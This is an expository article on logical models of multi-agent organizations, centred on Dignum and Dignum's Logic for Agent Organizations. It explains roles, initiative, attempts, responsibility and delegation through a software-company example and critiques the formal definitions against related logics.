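# Delegation and supervision in logical models of multi-agent organizations

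## What is an organization of agents, as logic describes it?

Logics of agent organizations are formal languages for describing groups that divide work among their members. They come from research on multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that studies how several programs, or programs and people, act alongside one another with some independence. A designer can use such a language to state who has a task, who may pass it to whom and what should happen when the work fails, and then deduce what follows. Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum built one of these languages, the Logic for Agent Organizations (LAO), and describe it at length in *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018).

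An organization, in their sense, has objectives that its members need not share and usually cannot reach alone. In what they call an institution, such as a marketplace with fixed rules, each trader pursues only private ends. A marketplace has no objective that its members must divide up and pass on, so it can be described without delegation.

### One module to deliver

Suppose a software company owes a customer one module. The director puts the project leader in charge of it, and the leader passes it to a programmer. People might call any of the three "responsible" for the module, but that one word covers at least four different facts.

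The leader has the task from the moment the director assigns it, before anyone writes any code, and would have it even if the leader could not program. The leader also has authority over the programmer, a standing right to demand results, even on days when there is nothing to deliver. Authority has limits. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a boss who can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but cannot ask for coffee at home.

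Ability is also distinct from authority. The director has authority over everyone, including the programmer, who has authority over no one, but may not know how to write the module that the programmer can write. A capable person may also sit idle because nobody in charge knows what they can do, and Dignum and Dignum include a store of shared organizational knowledge in their model partly to describe such cases.

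It must also be clear who answers for the module if it never appears. Suppose the programmer falls ill halfway through. Illness is a good excuse, and the leader did nothing wrong by delegating, but someone now has to find a replacement. The assignment, the chain of command and everyone's skills could all be clear without settling who that is. This example of supervision comes from Dignum and Dignum, and on their account the leader takes the task back.

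Royakkers and Verkerk (2009), in *Modeling Responsibility in Organizations*, analyse organizations slightly differently, by the integrality of tasks (roughly, how far a job forms a whole), the power to execute them and the information to make decisions. Information matters because a leader who has the task, the authority and the ability to respond to the illness will still do nothing if they never hear about it.

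### Roles and the agents who hold them

An agent is a person or a program that can act. A role is a position in the organization, and role enactment is the relation between an agent and a role it currently holds. For example, "project leader" is a role, and Mara, who leads the project this year, is an agent. If Mara resigns and Peter succeeds her, he inherits the module and the right to call on the programmer without anyone having to assign the task again.

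The main reason for defining organizations over roles is that the agents filling them can change. Dignum and Dignum had in mind open systems in particular, where outsiders build the agents, which then come and go. A description that named individual agents would go out of date with every departure. Separating roles from agents also makes it possible to compare two organizations with the same structure and different staff. The separation is common in the field. In *Autonomous Agents Adopting Organizational Rules*, van der Vecht, Dignum and Meyer use an organizational model to describe roles, norms and relations, but not the participants who will fill the roles.

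Losing a role does much more damage than losing an agent who holds one. In a case study of the Dutch gas market, Dignum and Dignum remove the role of the state monopolist, which had directed the trader, the shipper and the local transport manager. All three remain and are still competent, but the overall objective of providing gas belongs to no one, and the authority that connected them is gone.

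In LAO an organization is a list of seven components, each of which can differ from one moment to the next:

| Component | In the example |
|---|---|
| Members | Mara, Jonas and Ines |
| Roles | director, project leader, programmer |
| Role enactment | Ines is director, Mara project leader, Jonas programmer |
| Structural dependency | the director may demand results from the leader, and the leader from the programmer |
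| Desired facts | the module is ready |
| Objectives by role | which role is in charge of the module |
| Organizational knowledge | facts that any member can look up |

One agent can hold several roles, and several agents can share a role. To hold a role, an agent needs the capabilities that the role requires. The role may also give the agent new capabilities. For example, when Mara becomes leader, she gains the capability to put the programmer's role in charge of something. In LAO, agents act only as holders of roles. If Jonas writes the module, he writes it as programmer, and the model cannot represent him helping out as a friend.

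### Time that branches

To describe work in progress, a logic needs a picture of time. LAO uses states and transitions. A state is a way things may stand at one moment, given by the facts that hold then, and a transition is a step from one state to a possible next one. Several transitions can leave the same state, so the whole forms a tree, with a fixed past and an open future. A path is one complete route through it. The example makes a small tree:

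- State 0: the leader is in charge and the module is not ready. From here the story can go to state 1 or state 2.
- State 1: the leader has written the module alone, and it is ready.
- State 2: the leader has put the programmer in charge, and the module is not ready. States 3 and 4 can follow.
- State 3: the programmer has finished, and the module is ready.
- State 4: the programmer is ill and the module is not ready. States 5 and 6 can follow.
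- State 5: the leader has found a substitute, who has finished the module.
- State 6: nobody has done anything about the module, and nobody ever will.

A statement about the future now needs two parts. The first specifies whether it concerns all paths (∀) or at least one (∃). The second specifies when: at the next state (X), eventually (F), always (G), or until something else happens (U). At state 0, "on some path, eventually, the module is ready" is true because the module becomes ready on three of the four paths. "On all paths, eventually, the module is ready", or ∀F *ready*, is false because of the path that ends in state 6. It would be true if state 6 were removed. "On some path, the module is ready at the next state" is also true, since the leader could simply write it. In this tree, a rule of supervision only has to deal with state 6.

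The formal system behind this is CTL*, which Emerson and Halpern introduced in 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999). CTL* lets path words and time words combine freely, whereas its simpler relative CTL requires a path word directly in front of every time word. This freedom makes computation harder. Many modal logics use a diamond for "possibly", but in the journal version of LAO ◇φ means that on every path, φ holds now or later. The 2007 version, Dignum and Dignum's *A Logic for Agent Organizations*, is muddled on this point. It glosses the diamond as "always in the future" but uses it for "eventually", while its formal clause, read literally, makes ◇p true exactly when the simple fact p is already true.

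So far the tree shows what may happen but not who makes it happen. LAO therefore labels each transition with the agents who contribute to the change and their roles. The step from state 2 to state 3 is labeled with Jonas as programmer. The step to state 4 has no agent, which LAO allows, because nobody causes the illness. LAO builds on these labels with operators, each indexed by an agent, for being able to do something, attempting it and succeeding. E_Jonas *ready* means "Jonas sees to it that the module is ready". It specifies the agent and the outcome but not the means, so the organization can treat Jonas as a black box.

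Older logics of this kind did not represent time. In the version that Sergot's *Normative Positions* describes, E_aφ implies φ, so whatever an agent brings about is already true. The sentence "the module is not ready, but Jonas is seeing to it that it is" is then a contradiction, which makes unfinished work hard to describe. LAO avoids this problem by placing the outcome at the next state.

### Obligation

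Logicians usually express duties with an operator O, where Oφ means "it ought to be that φ"; φ is permitted when not-φ is not obligatory. On a common reading, Oφ is true when φ holds in every ideal alternative to the present state. Combining O with an action operator gives personal duties. In Sergot's example, a borrower b has a duty to return a library book (R), written OE_bR, "it ought to be that b brings it about that the book is back". This duty can hold even while the borrower does nothing, because the formula describes what should happen, not what does. Duties can also fall on people jointly. O(E_aφ ∨ E_bφ) means that the leader or the programmer ought to finish the module, and it can hold without either of them in particular having that duty. Sergot warns that OE_bR does not capture every sense of obligation. It misses, for example, the sense of being held accountable for making sure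 of something, so O alone does not express the last of the four facts in the example, answering for failure.

### Where LAO came from

The action operators grew out of legal theory. In 1913 the American jurist W. N. Hohfeld sorted legal relations into types such as duties, rights, privileges and powers. Stig Kanger later tried to make part of this exact by combining O with an operator for bringing something about. Hohfeld had four relations between two people with regard to an act, and Kanger's method gave 26. Lars Lindahl refined the count to 35, or 127 on a finer division. According to Sergot, Ingmar Pörn instead dropped O and nested the action operators, so that one agent brings it about that another brings something about. He used this to study control and influence, which are closely related to delegation.

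The subject matter came from organization theorists, who had long studied how structure moves information, divides labour and coordinates the parts, but seldom with definitions that a program could use. Logicians had such definitions but tended to treat one aspect at a time, often under unrealistic assumptions. Dignum and Dignum object, for instance, to logics of group power in which exactly one agent controls each basic fact. In the example, both the leader and the programmer might be able to write the module, but such a logic would give that ability to only one of them.

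LAO developed over several years. Dignum and Dignum (2006), in *Towards formal semantics for reorganization*, a technical report from Utrecht, listed ten requirements for a realistic model, none of which mentioned roles. The 2007 paper, for a workshop in Durham, added roles to the list but postponed them "for simplicity sake", so agents themselves stood in the chain of command and bore the responsibility. In that version, if Mara leaves, no one is responsible for the task. Dignum and Dignum (2009), a handbook chapter, kept the 2007 title, *A Logic for Agent Organizations*. The journal article, Dignum and Dignum (2011), *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, thoroughly revised the chapter, mainly by adding roles and their holders. It is dated 2011 in Delft's repository and 2012 in later bibliographies, and was posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2018. Dignum and Dignum (2012), in *A Formal Semantics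 for Agent (Re)Organization*, then described actions that change an organization.

By the time of the journal article the list of requirements had grown to twelve:

| A realistic model should… | 2007 paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| describe agents' abilities and activity without knowing their particular actions | yes | yes |
| accept that each agent's capabilities are limited | yes | yes |
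| describe the abilities and activity of groups | yes | yes |
| reflect the fact that activity takes time | yes | yes |
| express being responsible for a result | yes | in reduced form |
| tie the organization's objectives to its structure and its agents' activity | yes | yes |
| describe organizations in terms of roles | postponed | yes |
| relate roles to the agents who hold them | postponed | yes |
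| handle workflows, with ordered, parallel or incompatible tasks | not listed | left out |
| describe change in the organization and its membership | postponed | left out |
| handle limited resources and costs | postponed | left out |
| handle norms and their violation | postponed | left out |

Two of the gaps matter a good deal for supervision. Without costs, the leader can watch the programmer all day and never has to choose between checking someone else's work and doing her own.

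The absence of norms also affects what it means to be in charge. An obligation would leave state 6 in the tree and mark it as a violation. Dignum and Dignum instead make action part of the definition of being in charge. If a role is in charge of a task, some holder of the role will, on every path, eventually attempt the task or attempt to put a role in charge of it. A leader who is in charge of the module and forgets about it is therefore impossible in LAO, since no tree with such a leader in it counts as a model of the organization. Dignum and Dignum mention a weaker alternative, in which the holder only has an obligation to act. They call it important, but very complex once delegation is involved, and leave it for future work.

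## When does an agent try, and when does it succeed?

LAO defines being in charge in terms of an "attempt". In everyday speech, whether people are trying depends on what they intend, but Dignum and Dignum leave intentions out. Because LAO treats agents as black boxes, an attempt has to be visible from outside, through what an agent is capable of and which changes it is involved in.

For each agent and each state, a model in LAO lists the basic facts that the agent has the capability to change. It also labels each step with the names of the agents that influence it. Capabilities and labels are independent, so Jonas can be an excellent programmer and still influence nothing tomorrow because he is on a plane.

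Five operators follow, for an agent a, a state w and a result φ:

| Operator | True at state w when… | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| C_a φ (capability) | facts that a can change, set to true or false in some consistent combination, logically guarantee φ, and φ is false in at least one other state | a has what it takes |
| G_a φ (ability) | C_a φ holds, and at least one step from w that a influences leads to a state where φ is true | a could do it now |
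| H_a φ (attempt) | G_a φ holds, and every step from w that a influences leads to a state where φ is true | a is trying |
| IC_a (in control) | a influences every step from w | nothing can happen next without a |
| E_a φ (sees to it that) | H_a φ and IC_a both hold | a does it |

Dignum and Dignum deliberately start from capability because they want to know when it leads to action. Other abstract logics of action tend to start from successful action and derive capability from it, since whoever does a thing is able to do it. Dignum and Dignum find that true but uninteresting. In their account, shown in the table, a capable agent succeeds when it influences every possible next step and all of those steps lead to the result.

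An agent who can make a basic fact true can also make it false, so if Jonas is capable of finishing the module, he is also capable of leaving it unfinished. The same does not hold for compound results. Jonas is capable of making "the module or the manual is ready" true by finishing the module, but he is not capable of making it false if he has no control over the manual.

The 2007 version of LAO allowed Dignum and Dignum's combinations of facts to contradict themselves. An agent who could change one fact could therefore "make" it both true and false. Since a contradiction implies everything, that agent was capable of anything that was not true by logic alone. The journal version requires the combinations to be consistent, but it keeps an axiom that conflicts with this requirement: an agent capable of φ and capable of ψ is capable of both together. For example, Jonas is capable of making the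 module ready and capable of making it not ready, but he is not capable of doing both at once.

### Four possible next states

The following model adapts an example from Dignum and Dignum. At state w0, neither the module nor its manual is ready. Jonas can change whether the module is ready, and Mara can change whether the manual is. Four states can come next:

| Next state | Module | Manual | Label on the step |
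|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | ready | ready | Jonas, Mara |
| w2 | ready | not ready | Jonas |
| w3 | not ready | ready | Mara |
| w4 | not ready | not ready | nobody |

At w0, Jonas is capable of making the module ready, because this is on his list. He is also able to, because he influences the step to w1, where the module is ready. He attempts it, because he influences only the steps to w1 and w2, and the module is ready in both. He is not in control, since w3 and w4 can come about without him, so he does not see to it that the module is ready. He is not capable of "module and manual both ready", although he influences a step that leads there, because he cannot change the manual.

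If Jonas's name is put on all four steps, he is in control, but he no longer attempts to finish the module, because two of the steps he influences leave it unfinished. New labels can turn an attempt into successful action only if the result already holds in every next state.

Suppose Mara can program too, and she writes the module in the steps to w3 and w4. The module is now ready in all four next states. To keep the states distinct, suppose also that the customer knows about the module in w3 and w4 but not in w1 and w2. If Jonas's name is on only the steps to w1 and w2, he attempts to finish the module. If his name is on all four steps, E_Jonas *ready* is true, meaning that he sees to it that the module is ready.

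The relabeled model also reveals a weakness, because a label records that an agent contributed to a step but not which changes the agent made. On the way to w3 and w4, Jonas may have only told the customer, while Mara wrote all the code. LAO still counts him as having seen to it that the module is ready, because he is a capable programmer and his name is on every step.

The result need not be new either. Even if the module is ready today, Jonas can see to it that it is ready tomorrow. To express a change, one has to add that the module is not ready today.

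### What a failed attempt is

In the original four-state model, Jonas's attempt fails if the next state is w3 or w4, and he does not influence the step to either state. In general, if an agent attempts φ, every step it influences leads to φ, so the attempt can fail only through a step the agent does not influence. When that happens, the agent has contributed nothing to the actual outcome, and its attempt consists entirely in what would have happened on the other steps.

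Dignum and Dignum describe this more narrowly. They write that an attempt fails only when another agent interferes, and that they do not consider an environment that prevents the result with some probability. Their definitions also allow an attempt to fail without another agent's interference, because a step can have an empty label. The step to w4 has an empty label, and so does the programmer's illness in the earlier tree. In that tree, Jonas attempts to write the module at state 2, because the only step he influences ends with the module finished. The attempt fails when he falls ill. Their own example of supervision therefore depends on a kind of failure that their description of attempts excludes.

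Bad work is harder to model. Suppose Jonas is well, writes code all day and produces a module that crashes. He contributed to that step, so his name belongs on it. But then one of the steps he influences leads to a state without a working module, so at w0 he was able to produce one but was not attempting to. The possibility of such a step is enough to rule out an attempt, even on a day when the code turns out well. A modeler could leave Jonas's name off the bad step, but then the labels would no longer show who contributed to what.

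Dignum and Dignum defend part of this. In their example, a university lets a sociology lecturer try to teach a class on nuclear physics. The lecturer fails, and they would not call it a serious attempt because the lecturer obviously lacks the capability. An organization can reasonably take this view of people who cannot do the job. But their argument does not cover a competent programmer who has a bad day, and LAO excludes that attempt too. The exclusion matters for supervision because the leader's duty to take a task back starts from a failed attempt.

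Open choices have a similar effect. At state 0 of the earlier tree, Mara can write the module herself or put the programmer in charge of it. She influences both steps, and they have different results, so she attempts only "one or the other" and neither in particular. To represent her choosing one, the modeler has to add a state after her decision from which all her steps lead to the same result.

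Rival attempts are easy to express. Jonas can attempt to release the module while Ines attempts to stop the release, as long as no step is labelled with both their names. A shared step would end either with or without a release, so one of them would not count as making the attempt. But if Jonas sees to it that the module is released, it is released in every next state, so nobody is even able to bring about the opposite.

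### Results that need two agents

The customer wants the module and the manual together. Neither Jonas nor Mara is capable of that alone, but LAO also defines the five operators for groups. A group has the pooled capabilities of its members and influences every step that at least one member influences. Jonas and Mara are therefore capable of delivering both as a pair, and the step to w1 makes them able to do so.

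Adding Ines does not take the capability away, so the group of three is also capable of the delivery. Dignum and Dignum define joint capability to pick out the people who are needed. A group has joint capability for a result if it is capable of the result and no smaller group within it is. Jonas and Mara have joint capability for the delivery, but the group of three does not, because Jonas and Mara are capable of it without Ines.

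Individual attempts combine into a group attempt less readily than individual capabilities combine into a group capability. In the four-state model, Jonas attempts to finish the module and Mara attempts to finish the manual, but the pair does not attempt the delivery. A group attempt requires every step that any member influences to lead to the whole result, and the pair's steps include w2, where the manual is missing, and w3, where the module is missing. They would attempt the delivery together only if w1 were the only next state that either of them influenced. So when two people divide a job and either might finish first, each attempts their own part, but neither of them, alone or together, attempts the whole job.

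In the 2007 paper, a group is in control only if every member is on every label. The journal version requires only that each label include at least one member, which suits divided work better. If w4 were impossible, Jonas and Mara would be in control together under the journal definition but not under the 2007 one, because the step to w2 is labeled with Jonas alone.

The truth conditions are the same for an agent acting in a role, except that only the steps the agent influences in that role count, and its capabilities include any that the role adds. Two details are wrong. The first is the axiom that an agent who attempts something attempts it in every role it holds. Suppose Mara, the project leader, is also a tester and influences the next steps only as tester. She then counts as attempting to get the module tested, but as project leader she has no influence, so she lacks the ability that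 an attempt in that role requires. Dignum and Dignum note that ability does not carry over from one role to another, and the axiom fails for the same reason.

The other problem is more serious for an organization. A group of role holders counts as capable of a result only if one member, in a single role, is capable of the whole result, whereas the definition for plain agents pools the members' capabilities. Jonas and Mara are therefore capable of the delivery as a plain pair of agents, but not as programmer and leader. LAO defines supervision using the version for role holders, so under that definition a team that can succeed only by combining its skills cannot attempt the task, and therefore cannot fail at it. Pooling the capabilities of role holders as well would easily repair the mistake.

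### Action without time

The letters E, G and H come from *Action concepts for describing organised interaction* (Santos, Jones and Carmo, 1997), which distinguishes direct from indirect action, and successful action from action that may not succeed. In that paper's system, E_a φ means that agent a brings φ about directly. G_a φ means that a ensures φ indirectly, through some agent's action that follows a's own, and H_a φ means that a attempts φ. LAO keeps E and H but uses G for ability instead.

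Dignum and Dignum depart from this system mainly because it does not represent time and so cannot describe unfinished work. They also wanted explicit truth conditions where Santos and colleagues gave axioms. And they rejected the assumption that whoever brings something about indirectly cannot do it directly, since a leader who gets the programmer to write the module may be able to write it herself.

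However, LAO lost a useful notion for delegation when it gave up the old G. Santos and colleagues can write that Mara ensures that the module is ready, meaning that she sets Jonas to work and he delivers. In LAO, Mara can see to it that the programmer's role is in charge, and Jonas can later see to it that the module is ready, but each E covers a single step, and no operator combines the two steps into something that Mara achieved.

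The older notion of attempt is also broader, because it requires only that success is not guaranteed and does not specify where failure comes from. "Jonas attempts to make the module ready, and it is not ready" can therefore describe a programmer who wrote bad code as well as one who fell ill. *Action concepts for describing organised interaction* also combines its action operators with a logic of obligation, so unlike LAO it can express that Jonas ought to do something.

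### What groups can enforce

A different line of work starts from the power of groups. In the Coalition Logic of Propositional Control (CL-PC) of van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005), each agent controls a set of basic facts and chooses whether each is true or false. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) gives the truth condition for CL-PC's main operator, ◇_A. For a group A, ◇_A φ is true when A can set its own facts so that φ comes true while all other facts stay as they are. This operator is unrelated to LAO's diamond, which means "eventually". The 2014 paper also extends CL-PC so that agents can hand control to one another.

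In CL-PC, exactly one agent controls each fact, whereas in LAO several agents may be able to change the same fact. Dignum and Dignum's objection to exclusive control is fair to CL-PC but too broad as stated, because they direct it at logics based on Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), a widely used language for what a group can enforce whatever everyone else does. In the standard models of ATL, every agent picks an action, and any rule may determine the next state from the combination of actions, so facts don't need to be under any one agent's control. In *On Logics of Strategic Ability based on Propositional Control*, Belardinelli and Herzig treat exclusive control as a separate assumption and show that adding it to ATL, along with CL-PC's other assumptions, makes some strange principles valid. For example, a group that can enforce "p or q", for basic facts p and q, can enforce one of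 the two in particular. Their counterexample is a person who can throw a coin onto a chessboard but cannot choose whether it lands on a white square or a black one.

LAO handles the coin better, at least for attempts. If the thrower influences one step that ends on white and another that ends on black, the thrower attempts "white or black" but neither colour alone. The model must still include at least one colour among the facts the thrower can change, which overstates the thrower's skill.

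The coalition tradition also allows shared control. In *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games*, Belardinelli, Grandi and colleagues (2017) report that Gerbrandy was the first to study CL-PC without exclusive control, using a function that combines the agents' choices into one outcome. They then show how to turn a system with shared control into one with exclusive control. Each agent sets a private copy of the shared fact, and on the next turn an extra, artificial agent reads the copies and sets the real value. If Jonas and Mara can both affect the module, each submits a proposal and the artificial agent decides. The translation is efficient and does not change the answer to any ATL question about what groups can enforce. So although exclusive control is an unnatural way to describe an office, as Dignum and Dignum complain, it rules out less than their objection suggests.

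The two traditions they set aside also overlap. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) embeds CL-PC in a "sees to it that" logic for groups, which again does not represent time.

CL-PC can express some things that LAO cannot. Suppose Mara has finished the manual and only the module is missing. In CL-PC, Jonas can now bring it about that both are ready, because the manual stays as it is while he changes the module. In LAO he still cannot, since capability does not depend on which facts already hold. One could write separately that the manual is ready and that Jonas is able to finish the module, but no LAO operator would express that he is able to complete the delivery.

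CL-PC and ATL can also express guarantees. In CL-PC, two operators together express that Jonas can set his facts so that the module is ready however everyone else sets theirs. LAO cannot express this. Ability is too weak, because it requires only one good step, which may depend on Mara's help. Seeing to it is too strong, because it requires that Jonas is already acting and that every next state has the module. Labels do not record choices, so two steps labeled with Jonas's name could be two choices open to him or one choice whose outcome depends on Mara. ATL also covers strategies over many steps, such as whether Jonas can keep the module working from now on, whatever his colleagues do.

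## Which role is in charge of a task?

In LAO, every role has a list of objectives, which are basic facts that should come true. The list can differ from state to state. A role is in charge of a fact when that fact is on its list, and in charge of "the module and the manual are ready" when both facts are on it. Dignum and Dignum write this as incharge(O, r, φ), meaning that in organization O, role r is in charge of φ. In the example, the director puts "the module is ready" on the project leader's list. This does not put the programmer in charge of the module, even though he could write it and the leader has authority over him.

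A role can only be in charge of positive facts. The model lists the facts each role is in charge of, and leaving "the system crashes" off a role's list would not show whether the role must prevent crashes or has nothing to do with them. To put the leader in charge of preventing crashes, a modeler needs to list a positive fact such as "the system is stable".

### From assignment to initiative

A list does not make anyone act. Dignum and Dignum therefore add the notion of initiative, which they treat as one part of responsibility: agents whose role has the initiative must start by themselves and cannot wait for someone to ask. Role r has the initiative for φ at a state, written I_r φ, when there is an agent a such that:

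- a holds r at that state, and
- on every path, now or later, a acts in role r and either attempts φ or attempts to put some role q in charge of φ.

In symbols, the second condition is ◇(H_ar φ ∨ H_ar incharge(O, q, φ)), where H_ar stands for an attempt by a in role r. Attempts can fail, so initiative does not guarantee the result. One rule then connects the list to action, and it holds at every state of every model:

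incharge(O, r, φ) → I_r φ

Suppose the modeler adds a state to the earlier tree after each of Mara's two possible decisions at state 0. After she decides to write the module, every step she influences leads to a finished module, and after she decides to delegate, every step she influences leads to the programmer being in charge. Every path from state 0 now includes one of the two attempts, so the leader's role has the initiative. If the modeler adds a path on which Mara never makes either attempt, the role loses the initiative at state 0 and, by the rule, cannot be in charge there. State 6, where nobody will ever do anything about the module, can stay in the tree only if no role is in charge of the module there.

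A group of roles also has the initiative if a set of agents, each holding a role in the group, will together make one of the same two attempts. The definition as printed allows this set to be empty, which gives every group of roles the initiative for everything, but requiring at least one agent fixes this.

### Well-defined and successful organizations

An organization is well-defined if, for everything it desires, some role has the initiative. It is successful if its members are also capable of everything it desires. A successful organization may still fail to achieve what it desires, for instance because a member falls ill.

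| Situation in the software company | Well-defined? | Successful? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara will write the module or pass it to Jonas, and both can program | yes | yes |
| Mara will pass it to Jonas, who will only learn to program next month, and nobody else can | yes | not yet |
| Mara and Jonas can program, but nobody will ever attempt the module | no | no |

Earlier in the same article, Dignum and Dignum give a simpler test, by which an organization is well-defined if every desired fact is on some role's list. The two tests can give different results. If the module is on nobody's list but Jonas, as programmer, will write it anyway, the company fails the list test and passes the initiative test. If the company also wants a manual and puts a technical writer in charge of it, the company can pass the list test and fail the initiative test. Both facts are on a list, but the company now also desires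 "the module and the manual", and the initiative test requires a single role to have the initiative for both together. A company can therefore fail just because it has divided its work. Applying the initiative test only to basic facts would solve the problem.

The definition of success is also flawed. A group is capable of φ if some combination ψ of facts that it can change implies φ, but the printed clause requires the implication "if ψ, then φ" to be true only at the present state. An implication with a false first part counts as true, so any such ψ that is false now satisfies the clause. For example, a firm of accountants that can change only the ledger would count as capable of writing the module.

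The stricter condition for single agents, that ψ must logically guarantee φ, would exclude the Dutch gas market, where providing gas follows from buying it, transporting it and managing the local flow because of how the gas trade works, not because of logic. Requiring ψ to imply φ in every state of the model would exclude the accountants but allow the gas market.

### Responsibility defined through itself

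The 2007 version had no "in charge" predicate. In it, Dignum and Dignum defined an agent's responsibility, R_a φ, partly in terms of itself, as ◇(H_a φ ∨ H_a R_b φ) for some agent b. For example, Mara is responsible for the module if she will eventually attempt it or attempt to make someone responsible for it.

This does no harm as long as the chain ends with someone who attempts the task. But if Mara, the leader, spends all her time on other work, the definition does not settle whether she is responsible. In the definition, b can be Mara herself, and in this version every agent has authority over itself and so can make itself responsible. If we assume that Mara is responsible at every state, then all her steps lead to states where she is responsible, so she counts as attempting to be responsible and the assumption satisfies the definition. The assumption that she is never responsible is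 also consistent with it.

The "in charge" predicate removes the circularity because whether the programmer's role is in charge depends only on that role's list. We can therefore establish whether Mara attempts to put the role in charge without first knowing who has the initiative.

The predicate also separates who is assigned a task from who does it. In the 2007 version, whoever sees to a task is automatically responsible for it. If Ines, the director, writes the module she gave to Mara, Ines is responsible for it, and the model does not separately record that the job was Mara's. In the journal version, the leader's role is in charge and the director's role only has the initiative.

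### Can a leader in charge do nothing?

The rule is meant to exclude an idle leader, but the formula does not quite do so. In their explanation, Dignum and Dignum write that the holder must attempt the task or attempt to put *another* role in charge. In the formula, q can be any role, including the holder's own. Every role has authority over itself, and the holder of a role in charge can put any role under its authority in charge. So if Mara answers email as project leader, and her role is still in charge of the module afterwards, she counts as attempting to put her own role in charge of it, and she can repeat this indefinitely. Requiring q to differ from r fixes the problem.

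With that condition, however, the rule excludes too much. In the gas market before liberalization, the monopolist was in charge of providing gas, while the trader, the shipper and the local transport manager could each do one part of the job. The definition of initiative covers doing a task or passing it on whole, but the monopolist could only divide the task, so it would no longer satisfy the definition. Dignum and Dignum infer the monopolist's initiative from the rule without checking it against the definition.

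Bad assignments also become impossible. If Jonas cannot program, will never be able to, and has nobody to pass the module to, his role cannot have the initiative, so it cannot be in charge. Yet organizations sometimes give tasks to the wrong people. Dignum and Dignum themselves expect an organization that does not know its members' skills to try to put unsuitable roles in charge, and to find the right distribution only by trial and error.

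The definition also handles staff changes poorly, because it requires action from an agent who holds the role now. Suppose Mara resigns on Monday without having done anything, and her successor Peter writes the module on Wednesday. Under the definition, the leader's role cannot have been in charge of the module while Mara held it. A vacant role also cannot be in charge of anything, even briefly. This undermines a main reason for having roles, which is to keep responsibilities in place when people leave. It would be better to require action from whoever holds the role when the action is due.

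There is also no deadline. A leader who will write the module in ten years has the initiative today, and nobody watching a leader can tell on any given date that she will never act. Dignum and Dignum say in a footnote that they do not develop the issue of eventual action further.

Conversely, anyone who attempts something in a role gives that role the initiative for it. This follows from the definition, since "eventually" includes the present. Dignum and Dignum state it as an axiom, H_ar φ → I_r φ, and take it to mean that role holders only do things that support their role's objectives, but the axiom does not restrict what anyone attempts. If Jonas, acting as programmer, attempts to delete the customer's data, the programmer's role has the initiative for deleting it. To restrict him, an axiom would have to connect his attempts to what is on his role's list.

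### Duties that people can break

Dignum and Dignum acknowledge in their conclusion that real agents may not pursue their role's objectives, because they have other commitments and preferences. They postponed the obligation to take the initiative, which they think belongs in a richer model that would also cover how an agent decides whether to do a task or delegate it.

*Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency* (Carmo 2007), which draws partly on joint work with Olga Pacheco, describes one difficulty of combining obligations with delegation. In the standard logic of obligation, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. In an action logic without time, "Mara brings it about that Jonas writes the module" implies "Jonas writes the module". So if Mara ought to get Jonas to write it, Jonas ought to write it, even if she has no authority over him. Carmo finds this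 unacceptable and suggests an obligation operator under which the consequences of something obligatory are not always obligatory.

Carmo then attaches duties to roles:

O_r φ means that for every agent a, if a holds r, then O E_a:r φ

Here E_a:r φ means that a, acting in role r, brings about φ. Roles never act. Duties begin with the organization, such as when it signs a contract with a customer. Its statute assigns them to roles, and the holders of those roles inherit them. In the example, the company owes the module, the statute assigns that duty to the leader's role, and so Mara ought to deliver it as leader. If she does nothing, the duty still exists and she has violated it.

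Such violations are expected in the model. Pacheco (2001) explains in *Especificação Normativa de Agentes Institucionais e da Interacção entre Agentes* that norms describe ideal behavior without ruling out departures from it, so a system must be able to detect violations and respond to them while it keeps running.

Carmo insists that duties fall on individual agents, because when a duty goes unfulfilled it must be clear who may face punishment. A duty that falls on "some member of the team" doesn't make this clear. But giving every member the whole task can be absurd. If a football team has to score five goals, that doesn't mean every player has to score five. Carmo instead holds that each player ought to bring about, or at least attempt to bring about, the team's scoring five goals.

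Dignum and Dignum end by asking whether anyone can be obliged to attempt something, and say that nobody had yet combined obligations with a logic that distinguishes attempting, achieving and not acting. Carmo's formula already combines them, although it doesn't represent time. *Action concepts for describing organised interaction* did so as early as 1997. It also examines when an organization recognizes that an agent has fulfilled an assigned responsibility, which matters if Jonas writes the module that Mara had a duty to deliver.

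A role's duties should not depend on who holds it. Pacheco imagines a company whose administrators may all attend the general assembly of the football club Benfica because they are members of the club. Their role as administrators does not give them this right.

Carmo's formula does not fully separate a role's duties from those of its current holders if it is evaluated at a single moment. Suppose Mara is the only project leader and her personal contract obliges her, as leader, to write weekly reports. Every current leader then has that duty, so the formula assigns it to the role, although a successor such as Peter would not inherit it. If the role is vacant, the formula assigns it every possible duty, because there is no holder for whom the condition could fail. Pacheco warns against inferring a role's duties from those of its current holders. The formula works better as shorthand for a standing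 rule about whoever holds the role at any time.

The two approaches describe the project leader as follows, assuming that in LAO she can satisfy the rule only by attempting the task or passing it to another role:

| What happens | LAO | Duties attached to roles |
|---|---|---|
| Mara never does anything about the module | her role cannot be in charge of it | she violates her duty |
| Mara has not started but certainly will | her role has the initiative | her duty is unfulfilled, and without time the logic cannot distinguish this from never acting |
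| Mara attempts the module and fails | her role had the initiative | she has not fulfilled a duty to deliver, but has fulfilled a duty to attempt |
| Mara leaves before doing anything, and Peter writes the module | her role cannot have been in charge while she held it | Peter has the duty once he becomes leader |

LAO's rule lets a designer deduce from the lists of objectives alone that someone will act on every task. That is reasonable if the company writes all its own programs and builds them to pursue their roles' objectives. But in the open systems that interested Dignum and Dignum, the company cannot count on the agents to cooperate. Attaching duties to roles does not allow the same deduction, since Mara may ignore her duty. It does let the director describe an idle leader as breaching a duty and specify in advance what should happen then.

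## What gives one role the power to delegate to another?

In LAO, Mara can delegate the module to the programmer's role only because her role both has authority over that role and is in charge of the module. A leader who is in charge of a task but has authority over nobody has to do it herself, and a leader with authority over programmers cannot delegate the sales department's tasks to them.

### Authority between roles

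A role's power to delegate to another comes from structural dependency, written r ≤ q, which holds when the holder of role r may demand results from the holder of role q. Dignum and Dignum treat this relation as reflexive, so every role has authority over itself. They also treat it as transitive, so if the director has authority over the leader and the leader has authority over the programmer, the director has authority over the programmer. The relation extends to groups of roles. In a construction company, the managers as a group have authority over the workers if every worker answers to at least one manager, even if no manager can direct both the carpenters and the plumbers.

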